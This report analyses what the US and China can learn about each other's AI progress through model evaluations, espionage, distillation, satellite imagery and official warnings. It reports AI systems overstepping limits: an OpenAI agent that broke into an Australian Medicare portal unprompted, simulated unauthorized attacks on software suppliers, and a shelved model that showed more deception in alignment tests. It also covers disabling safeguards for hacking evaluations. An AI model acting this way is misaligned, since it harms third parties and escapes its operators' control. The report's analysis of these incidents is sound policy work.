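CAISI also gives models equal budgets of tokens, the chunks of text they process, regardless of price. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. Extra attempts are especially useful in hacking because attackers can often easily tell whether an attack has worked.

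CAISI is hardly neutral. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, its tasks include evaluating adversaries' systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards, so a finding that China is well behind suits its mission.

These objections cast more doubt on the precision of the eight-month figure than on its general direction. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores, and Epoch, which uses a different index, places V4 Pro at about the same level. For a government, underestimating a model that anyone can download would be worse than overestimating it, and several of the objections suggest that CAISI's methods tend to underestimate.

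### What companies and public testers disclose about danger

A capability warning would concern one specific danger, and American companies already publish a good deal about such dangers. OpenAI has defined danger thresholds in advance since December 2023, and it calls the highest one for hacking Critical. OpenAI says a model can reach this threshold by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. Before releasing such a model, the company told the public that it might have one.

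That model, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3, 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). In the system card, a safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reports the results of tests in which the model attacked real software and hardware. The model succeeded in 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

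*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by Britain's AISI on December 1, reports tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

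The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Although the results are strong evidence of what the model can do, they are weak evidence of what a criminal could do with the public version against an alert company.

The imaginary warning earlier in this report told a rival that a model could break into a defended corporate network unaided and had done so in nine of ten runs. AISI published nearly the same finding, with a higher success rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's national cybersecurity agency also said organizations must reassess their resilience now. A confidential American message to Beijing on December 2 would have added very little about the model's hacking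 ability. To be useful on that point, it would have had to arrive before the publications.

Public reports sometimes cover misbehavior too. On September 28, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI has also published an incident report about an agent's behavior during one of the institute's own tests.

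The Chinese company Z.ai issued its own public warning on August 14. It announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the announcement the same day, so American officials could read about it then.

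Rivals learn all this only if companies choose to publish it. The companies also define the thresholds, and a frightening result can serve as advertising. Tests by AISI and Irregular make OpenAI's statement easier to believe, but a rival has no right to such reports and can't count on getting the next one.

### Who can test whom?

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models without needing permission and ran them on its own cloud servers, so neither company could watch the tests or cut them off. CAISI could examine the models' safeguards as well as their abilities, and found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help on ten exploit-development tasks. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards.

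American evaluators keep learning from an open model long after its release. In late October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Americans already knew from Z.ai's warning in August that the model was dangerous, but access to the weights let them find out how it was dangerous and how much an attack would cost.

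A Chinese institute that wanted to test GPT-6.2 Astra would be in a much worse position. OpenAI keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an interface the company controls. The safeguards would be on, so the tests would show the minimum the model can do, and the institute could easily underestimate its full abilities. OpenAI might also close the institute's account after repeated hacking experiments. When CAISI tests closed American models for their full abilities, it uses versions with some of these safeguards disabled.

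Allies get better access than rivals. AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment and then received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. The company had kept improving the model, so even a close ally's published result was soon out of date.

Although Chinese models are generally more open than American ones, Epoch lists some, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an interface, and the joint test of Kimi K3 showed how much harder evaluation is before the weights are released. But for now Beijing depends more on what American companies and British testers choose to publish than Washington does on Chinese publications. If publication stopped, Beijing would learn more from an American warning about a closed model than Washington would from a Chinese warning about an open one.

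### What papers still reveal

Tests show what a model can do, and papers can help explain how its developer built it. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and by January 31 Epoch had published an analysis of its architecture and training cost.

By a widely used rule of thumb, the number of calculations needed to train a model is about six times the number of parameters it uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but they need the developer to disclose how much data it used.

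Developers increasingly don't disclose details of their training data. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, but chipmaker NVIDIA's page for the model lists the training data's size, collection method and labeling methods as undisclosed. The page does give a technical detail about how Moonshot trained the model to run with less precise numbers, which saves memory. Such details can help a competitor cut costs, but they don't explain where the model's abilities came from.

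Less information is available on closed American models. Epoch rates its training-compute estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, as likely and its entry for GPT-5 as speculative, and it gives no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Some blanks may only mean that Epoch hasn't finished its work, but outsiders clearly know less about how American companies build their newest models than they did three years ago.

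Even a short announcement can help a competitor decide what to try. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same 753-billion-parameter design as GLM-5.2 but went through more extensive post-training, the stage after initial training. An American laboratory can infer that Z.ai improved the model's hacking and coding skills without making it larger. The laboratory would still have to work out what tasks Z.ai used in post-training and how Z.ai rewarded success.

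### The limit of public evidence

All these sources describe models that someone has released or written about. In May 2026, Epoch's list included Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, marked as unreleased and without a score. Nobody outside the company had the model to test. If a company hasn't announced an unreleased model, the list may have no entry for it.

This affects the lag estimates too, because they compare release dates. Suppose an American company holds a finished model for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases an equally capable model eight months later, after holding it for one month. The releases are eight months apart, but the Chinese company finished its model eleven months after the American company did.

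## What do rivals learn from espionage, satellites and people who change jobs?

A rival state can learn about a company's unreleased models by hacking the company, recruiting an employee, photographing its data centers from space or talking to researchers who have left. Some strategists believe these methods already let the major powers follow each other's most ambitious AI projects. If they are right, few official warnings would surprise a rival.

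### A theory that needs good spies

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its deterrence theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on the belief that states can spy on rival AI developers, because they can sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance only if they notice it in time. The paper refers to "the relative ease of (cyber) espionage and sabotage" and makes espionage the lowest rung on its ladder of hostile measures. At that level, spies read a developer's workplace messages, get into employees' devices and watch its buildings. The three authors think one previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most companies.

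They also considered a proposal for a secretive American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence in the desert. They argued that satellites would easily spot the site and that a large share of the top researchers the project needed would be Chinese nationals.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced states can get at the companies' information. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects China to track American AI closely because it has capable spies and American companies probably can't keep them out. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.

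This argument is reasonable, but its evidence for what spies know is how weak the defenses look. The chapter on MAIM describes no known case of spying on an AI company. Its historical example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. Successful operations usually stay secret, so we can't tell from the public record how much spy agencies see.

Hendrycks and his co-authors, too, doubt that espionage is enough. They call the surveillance of rival AI projects a "wicked problem", one that has no clear end point and requires constant adaptation. They also want states to press each other for inspections so that they "need not rely on espionage alone", and inspections would add little if spies reliably saw everything that mattered.

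### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Court cases show what people have stolen from AI companies. In one of the best documented, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

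In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On August 20 the trial judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as reported in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

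The files described Google's custom chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. They would help a competitor build an AI data center, but a government couldn't learn from them whether a particular model could break into a defended network.

If a thief as disorganized as Ding could keep copying files for almost a year, trained spies could probably take more. But his case can't show how much a professional intelligence service would steal, because prosecutors bring cases against people who are caught, who may not be typical of those who steal files.

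A well-placed spy could make a warning redundant. A spy who can read a testing team's messages might see the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation within hours, long before any government sent a notice. But the spy needs access to the right team at the right time, and analysts at home have to pick that message out of everything else their agency collects.

### Distillation shows what a released model can do

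Chinese companies have also learned from American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The technique is common, but American companies forbid some uses of it in their terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation early in 2026, and the White House did so in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

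In September, the US signals intelligence agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI published the most detailed official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

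The companies hid the source of their questions by sending them through cloud providers, resellers and gray-market proxy services called "transfer stations". They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another.

A developer that has asked a model millions of questions knows a lot about its abilities. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, so its engineers presumably know Fable 5's strengths well. But training on another model's answers, known as distillation, requires a model that outsiders can question, so a rival can't distill an unreleased model without a spy or a leak.

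The answers may also become less trustworthy. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter" the answers their models give to suspected distillers, to make the copied data less useful. A Chinese laboratory trying to measure a model's abilities could then underestimate them without realizing it. Some Chinese companies already check the quality of answers for signs of such countermeasures.

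The same document gives some idea of what American agencies know about Chinese companies. The agencies matched American models to the Chinese ones that learned from them and listed the skills involved. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. They didn't explain how they knew this, but American AI companies can see the requests that reach their servers. For example, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, for internal software work and may have exposed some of its own code that way.

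The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but this is unclear. They described the Chinese government's role only as "likely".

### What satellites can see

A large AI data center is hard to hide because it needs a lot of cooling equipment. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't house powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have many more. Cottier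 and Bye estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that these four could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored "ghosts" around the fans, which indicated that the fans were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be operating by August 2026.

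Satellites can't see the chips inside the building, so Cottier and Bye inferred their number from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, or roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

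The 90% range for the total is 36,000 to 141,000, so the high end is almost four times the low end. Even at the high end, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, so the method can show that one site is much bigger than another.

Satellite imagery can also give long notice. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows workers clearing land in October 2023, 20 months before the first AI building was running. Epoch expects another building, already under construction in August 2026, to open in early 2028. An official warning that a model had crossed a capability threshold couldn't come that early, because the model wouldn't exist yet.

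But satellite images of a building don't show what its chips are doing. Epoch puts Horinger's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ low-precision calculations a second. If all its chips could work on one job at 30% of that speed, the earlier example's training run of 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations would take about 28 hours. The same rooftop fans would run if the chips spent that time answering customers' questions, and the images wouldn't show whether a model trained there was dangerous.

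National totals are even less certain than the figures for one site. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They mapped more than 1,000 facilities and arrived at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. These totals cover data centers of all kinds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power without better information, for example from identity checks on customers, though it allows that the government may have a good secret estimate.

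Government satellites and signals interception may well reveal more than commercial satellite images. A state that could track a site's electricity use hour by hour might be able to tell a long training run from ordinary customer traffic. It would still need a source inside the company to learn how the model then performed in a hacking test.

### What a researcher takes to a new job

Researchers who change jobs remember which training methods worked and which expensive ideas failed, even if they copy no files. This knowledge rarely appears in papers, and it can save a competitor months of experiments.

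China's government encourages experts to move to China. Ding applied in late 2023 to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, and wrote that he wanted to help China have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". His case involved both a job change and theft, but most people who move between AI companies or countries do so legally. Counting them wouldn't show how much useful knowledge they took with them, because one person who ran a key training project may know more than 50 who didn't.

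Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. A researcher who left an American company in late 2025 would have missed the work behind most of the rapid gains that Epoch recorded by April 2026, unless former colleagues kept them informed.

Such a person could still improve a rival's estimates before any warning. If a former employee says that the company usually keeps a finished model for four months before releasing it, analysts can assume that something better than the public model probably exists, even without a source inside. They would then learn almost nothing from a warning limited to "we have an unreleased model," and would still have to guess whether the new model was slightly better at hacking or had crossed a dangerous threshold.

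### Why did DeepSeek R1 surprise Washington?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1. The company said that R1 beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several benchmarks, and that it had built its models for far less money than American companies spent on theirs. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that senior officials from both the Biden and the Trump administrations said they were surprised.

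Public signs of DeepSeek's work had existed for more than a year. In 2023, Chinese media had published flattering profiles of the company that described its aim of building artificial general intelligence. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, had written about it several times. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year, about $34 million, toward their computing costs. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024. DeepSeek had released V3, the model it built before R1, in December.

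The Cipher Brief concludes that US intelligence probably hadn't gone beyond initial research to give a proper warning about DeepSeek. This may be right, but what the agencies knew beforehand is classified. They may have missed the company, or written a good report that nobody senior read. Officials may also have known about DeepSeek and been surprised only by the reaction, including the shock to financial markets. The article argues for giving more resources to intelligence on foreign technology, which is easier to justify if the agencies failed.

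Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were. Many Chinese startups had admiring press coverage and ambitious goals, and most didn't produce a model comparable to R1.

The case is still a problem for the claim that a warning would be redundant, because secrecy can't explain the surprise. A state may have access to published information that doesn't reach the people who make its decisions. A note from Beijing in late 2024 might have contained few facts that a diligent analyst couldn't find, but senior American officials might still have learned from it which company to watch.

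### Arnold's four problems

Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold used the R1 case against MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that the United States and China will often misread each other's progress. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it is racing toward superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. In a false negative, American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China could reach superintelligence first.

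Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors:

- **Poor proxies.** States watch computing power, chips and data centers, but better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. He cites R1 as an example.
- **Speed.** A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival had a clear picture of what had happened.
- **Dispersed development.** At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, and some have several sites. Intelligence services have to watch them all.
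- **Escalation through spying.** An agent who monitors a rival's progress can look just like one who steals its secrets to overtake it. States may respond with more secrecy, and even with false information about how advanced they are.

The satellite study of Horinger supports his point about proxies. An analyst who counted buildings and ignored cooling towers would have mistaken the northern zone for AI capacity. Hendrycks and his co-authors also support the point in discussing sabotage. They note that training results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, which would help saboteurs disguise their work. If so, a spy who knew everything about a company's chips and plans would still have to wait for the tests, as the company does.

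R1 is a less clear example than Arnold suggests. If the three US agencies are right that DeepSeek relied heavily on distilled data, R1's published cost was low partly because DeepSeek used American models' answers. American intelligence would then also have needed to watch the use of those answers, an input that isn't on Arnold's list.

### How MAIM's defenders reply

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They argue that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, even without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections and regular talks about thresholds would reduce them. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race. It gives little support to the redundancy claim, though, because they concede that rivals may not see each other's AI progress clearly.

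Their reply on speed is more convincing. Some critics fear that AI systems that design their successors could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals time to notice. Delaney agrees, and considers a sudden jump unlikely given the fairly steady progress so far. The jump in hacking ability that AISI recorded in April 2026 gives some reason for caution, because one dangerous skill may improve suddenly even while general ability rises steadily.

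The number of laboratories may also matter less for MAIM than Arnold fears. A state that wants to detect a bid for world dominance is looking for a project that runs a gigantic data center for months. Few sites are big enough, and satellites can find them. But a capability warning may concern a single test result at one of a dozen companies, with no change visible from outside. Rivals could therefore monitor each other well enough for MAIM and still learn something from a warning.

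Delaney adds a different reason for doubt, which is that even excellent spies would find it much easier to follow an unprecedented technology than to predict its effects. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing could have an accurate picture of an American project and still not see what it would mean. A warning could help even if it revealed no new test score, because the people who built the model may understand its dangers sooner than foreign analysts.

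### Do the two sides see equally well?

Arnold thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States. American society is open, and security at American AI companies has been poor. China's government faces few limits on surveillance at home and has close ties to leading Chinese companies. However, American evaluators can download many of China's best models.

| Source | Washington's view of Chinese AI | Beijing's view of American AI |
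|---|---|---|
| Released models | Often has the full weights | Mostly has access that American companies control |
| Spies | Face strong domestic surveillance | Face an open society and weaker security |
| Data centers | Satellite images, but some major companies publish no accounts | Satellite images, plus many companies' financial filings |
| Traffic between the two | American companies can record Chinese users' requests | Chinese users see only the answers |

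The second row is the least certain. It relies mostly on the judgment of outside experts, since neither country publishes its intelligence successes.

At least one well-informed person in China thinks he lacks a clear view of the most advanced American models. In January 2026 Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), said that the gap with the United States might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). Tang runs a business and presumably doesn't read intelligence reports. But if China's spies had full information about those models, they weren't sharing it with everyone who could use it.

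Beijing depends on spies for much of what it knows about the newest American models, while Washington learns much of what it knows about Chinese models from the companies that make them. Either government could lose its source. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, but if Chinese companies started keeping their strongest models private for months, Washington would lose its best source and have to rely on spies, who find China hard to infiltrate.

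### Will tighter security close these channels?

American officials are trying to make theft and distillation harder. The three agencies want AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their maximum allowance, and to share what they find with cloud providers. Arnold already saw some signs in 2025 that companies were taking security more seriously.

Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, but MAIM also depends on rival states being able to see what those companies are doing. Delaney lists one option for MAIM's supporters, which is to stop short of "cybersecurity level 5", the top of a five-level scale, meant to resist the most capable states. Companies would then keep out criminals while leaving governments some view of their work. That would be a strange thing to ask of a company, since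 a foreign intelligence service that can read its test results may also be able to steal the model.

Rivals will learn more from official warnings if security improves. In the earlier worked example, a fully reliable notification system added 0.19 bits for a rival with good spies and 0.62 bits for one with weaker spies. Better security could move a rival from the first case to the second, more than tripling what it learned from the official channel.

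AI models that can break into a hardened company network in a test could also help an intelligence service break into an AI developer's network. The company that builds such a model can use it first to find and fix its own weaknesses, but once the model is on sale, attackers can use it to look for any the company missed.

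## Which facts would a rival learn only by being told?

Few facts about an AI model stay secret forever, so what matters is how long a rival would take to learn one without a warning. Several events in 2026 give some idea of this, because we know roughly who found something out, when, and how the news reached outsiders. But these examples include only facts that somebody eventually disclosed, so they probably understate how long facts stay hidden.

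### Models that outsiders can't use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Before then, its staff were using the model internally and no rival could test it.

Beijing noticed the model afterwards. In September, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published an article on AI risks in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. A spy chief would be unlikely to publicly name a model that his agents had discovered in secret. The article is therefore good evidence that Beijing follows announced models, but it is no evidence either way on whether Beijing learns of unannounced ones.

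OpenAI disclosed a different unreleased model by publishing the model's work. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which means it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Mathematicians could check the results without using the model, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. A company could hardly demonstrate a new hacking skill the same way, because it would have to publish hundreds of working attacks.

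The model must have existed for some time before October 6, since it had to attempt the problems first. A foreign government reading the manuscripts would learn a lot about the model's mathematical ability, but not how long OpenAI had been using it or what else it could do.

The press reported GPT-6.1 Astra's safety problems before any official warning did. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but on September 28 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved it (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

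An official American warning about GPT-6.1 Astra in early October would have repeated the main point of a newspaper story. But it could have revealed the test results, or whether OpenAI's engineers were still using the model, since a company can keep using a model itself after canceling its release.

### Will companies keep more models to themselves?

A company has to release products to win customers, which limits how long it can hide its progress. Months can still pass before a release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4 in 2023.

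Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers what companies would do with models that can meaningfully contribute to building better ones. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or government intervention.

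The researchers' most common argument for secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. A company that sells such a model helps its competitors do research. In ten interviews, researchers pointed out that computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for the company's own experiments. Six raised security or the spread of dangerous abilities.

In ten interviews, however, participants argued that secrecy is less likely because companies need revenue and investors. One startup founder thought other people overrated the chances of secrecy, because laboratories have to raise billions of dollars a year and show growth. Some participants also expected insiders to leak milestones or companies to boast about them.

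The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal networks and recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so the participants hadn't seen the models of 2026. But the disagreement concerned incentives that still exist, and one participant described a compromise that would be hard for a rival to detect. A company could train a very strong model, keep it in-house, and use it to train cheaper models for sale. Foreign engineers testing the cheaper models would consistently underestimate what the company had.

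In these interviews, "internal" generally meant hidden from the public but not necessarily from the company's own government, so a warning could come from officials who had known about a model for months.

Only five firms, all American, met the study's definition of a frontier company, so the study provides little evidence about China. Outsiders there also mostly learn of a model when its developer chooses to release or announce it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

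### Who knew about the Medicare breach?

The incident with the clearest dates is from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
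|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
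| September 24 | By now, the Australian government has told the public | 97 |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

Apparently, nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach for up to 54 days, until the company found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A hotline between governments would have been useless during that time because no official had anything to report. After finding the breach, OpenAI waited another 29 days before writing to Australia.

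OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day, and they saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. A staffed government channel might have cut that delay by several days, but 83 of the 92 days had passed before OpenAI sent anything.

Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response. Australia is a close American ally with an open press and a parliament that can demand documents. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server, the ministry would have had to find the intrusion in its own logs or wait for someone to disclose it.

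Skilled Chinese analysts might well have found the break-in sooner than OpenAI did, but they would have seen an intruder reading files. Only OpenAI had the agent's instructions and the record of its run, so the analysts couldn't have known from their own server that the intruder was an AI agent working on a question about medical spending, or that nobody had told it to break in.

### The secret weaknesses in encryption

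In late 2026, American companies and officials were withholding a discovery that mattered to every government. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, and it relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve.

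The news passed from one group to another in stages:

1. **From the companies to the US government.** Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly". They didn't disclose when they found them.
2. **From the United States to Britain.** Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the center had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.
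3. **To other technology companies.** Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said that someone had briefed Cloudflare too. Eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's advice as soon as it came out.
4. **From the US government to everyone.** On December 2, the NSA and two other US offices announced that AI companies had found problems affecting some encryption in use. They added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

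China could read the public announcement, and its state broadcaster had carried the story by December 4, in CGTN's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). Britain got its information privately, but nothing in the American or British statements suggests that Washington told Beijing directly.

Public reports don't settle how long American officials had known about the hidden weaknesses. Reuters reported on December 6 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on breaking encryption at the NSA's request. One of its unnamed sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. If the NSA asked for that pause because of the weaknesses, it knew about them at least a month before it told the public, and perhaps more than two. But it may have had other reasons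 to ask. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, also reported on December 8 that the agency had pushed back on reports that it requested a pause.

The secret had also begun to leak. On November 30, two days before the official announcement, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography. A foreign intelligence service could have guessed from this that something important had happened, but could hardly have guessed what it was.

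### What outsiders worked out for themselves

The timing of a separate discovery made it harder to guess what the warning was about. On November 30, Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack against lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* two days later that it was unclear whether the government's warning referred to the same research. Whitehouse settled the matter on December 3 by saying that the hidden discovery concerned different algorithms, which were already in use, and was "not in the same ballpark".

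A rival that relied only on public papers could have studied the wrong discovery, and one sentence from an official who knew the right one was enough to correct that mistake.

Neither government named the affected algorithms, so cryptographers looked for clues in the NSA's technical advice. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their attempts. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains an encryption library for the Go programming language, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that someone may have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used method, without a quantum computer. Security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken". He cautioned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. To them, it can mean that an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody can yet carry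 it out in practice.

These guesses may be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say anyone had weakened the listed algorithms. None were approved for US national security systems, so the agency could have listed them without a new discovery. But Chinese cryptographers can read the same advice and make the same inferences. The NSA may therefore have revealed more to Beijing by telling its own operators what to remove than it would have in a diplomatic message.

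How the attack works and what it would cost still seem to be secret. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and decided not to publish their methods.

### A rival could discover the same weakness

A rival can find a weakness in mathematics without learning anything about the sender, which isn't true of any other fact discussed so far. The companies stressed that the weaknesses "have always existed" and that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research.

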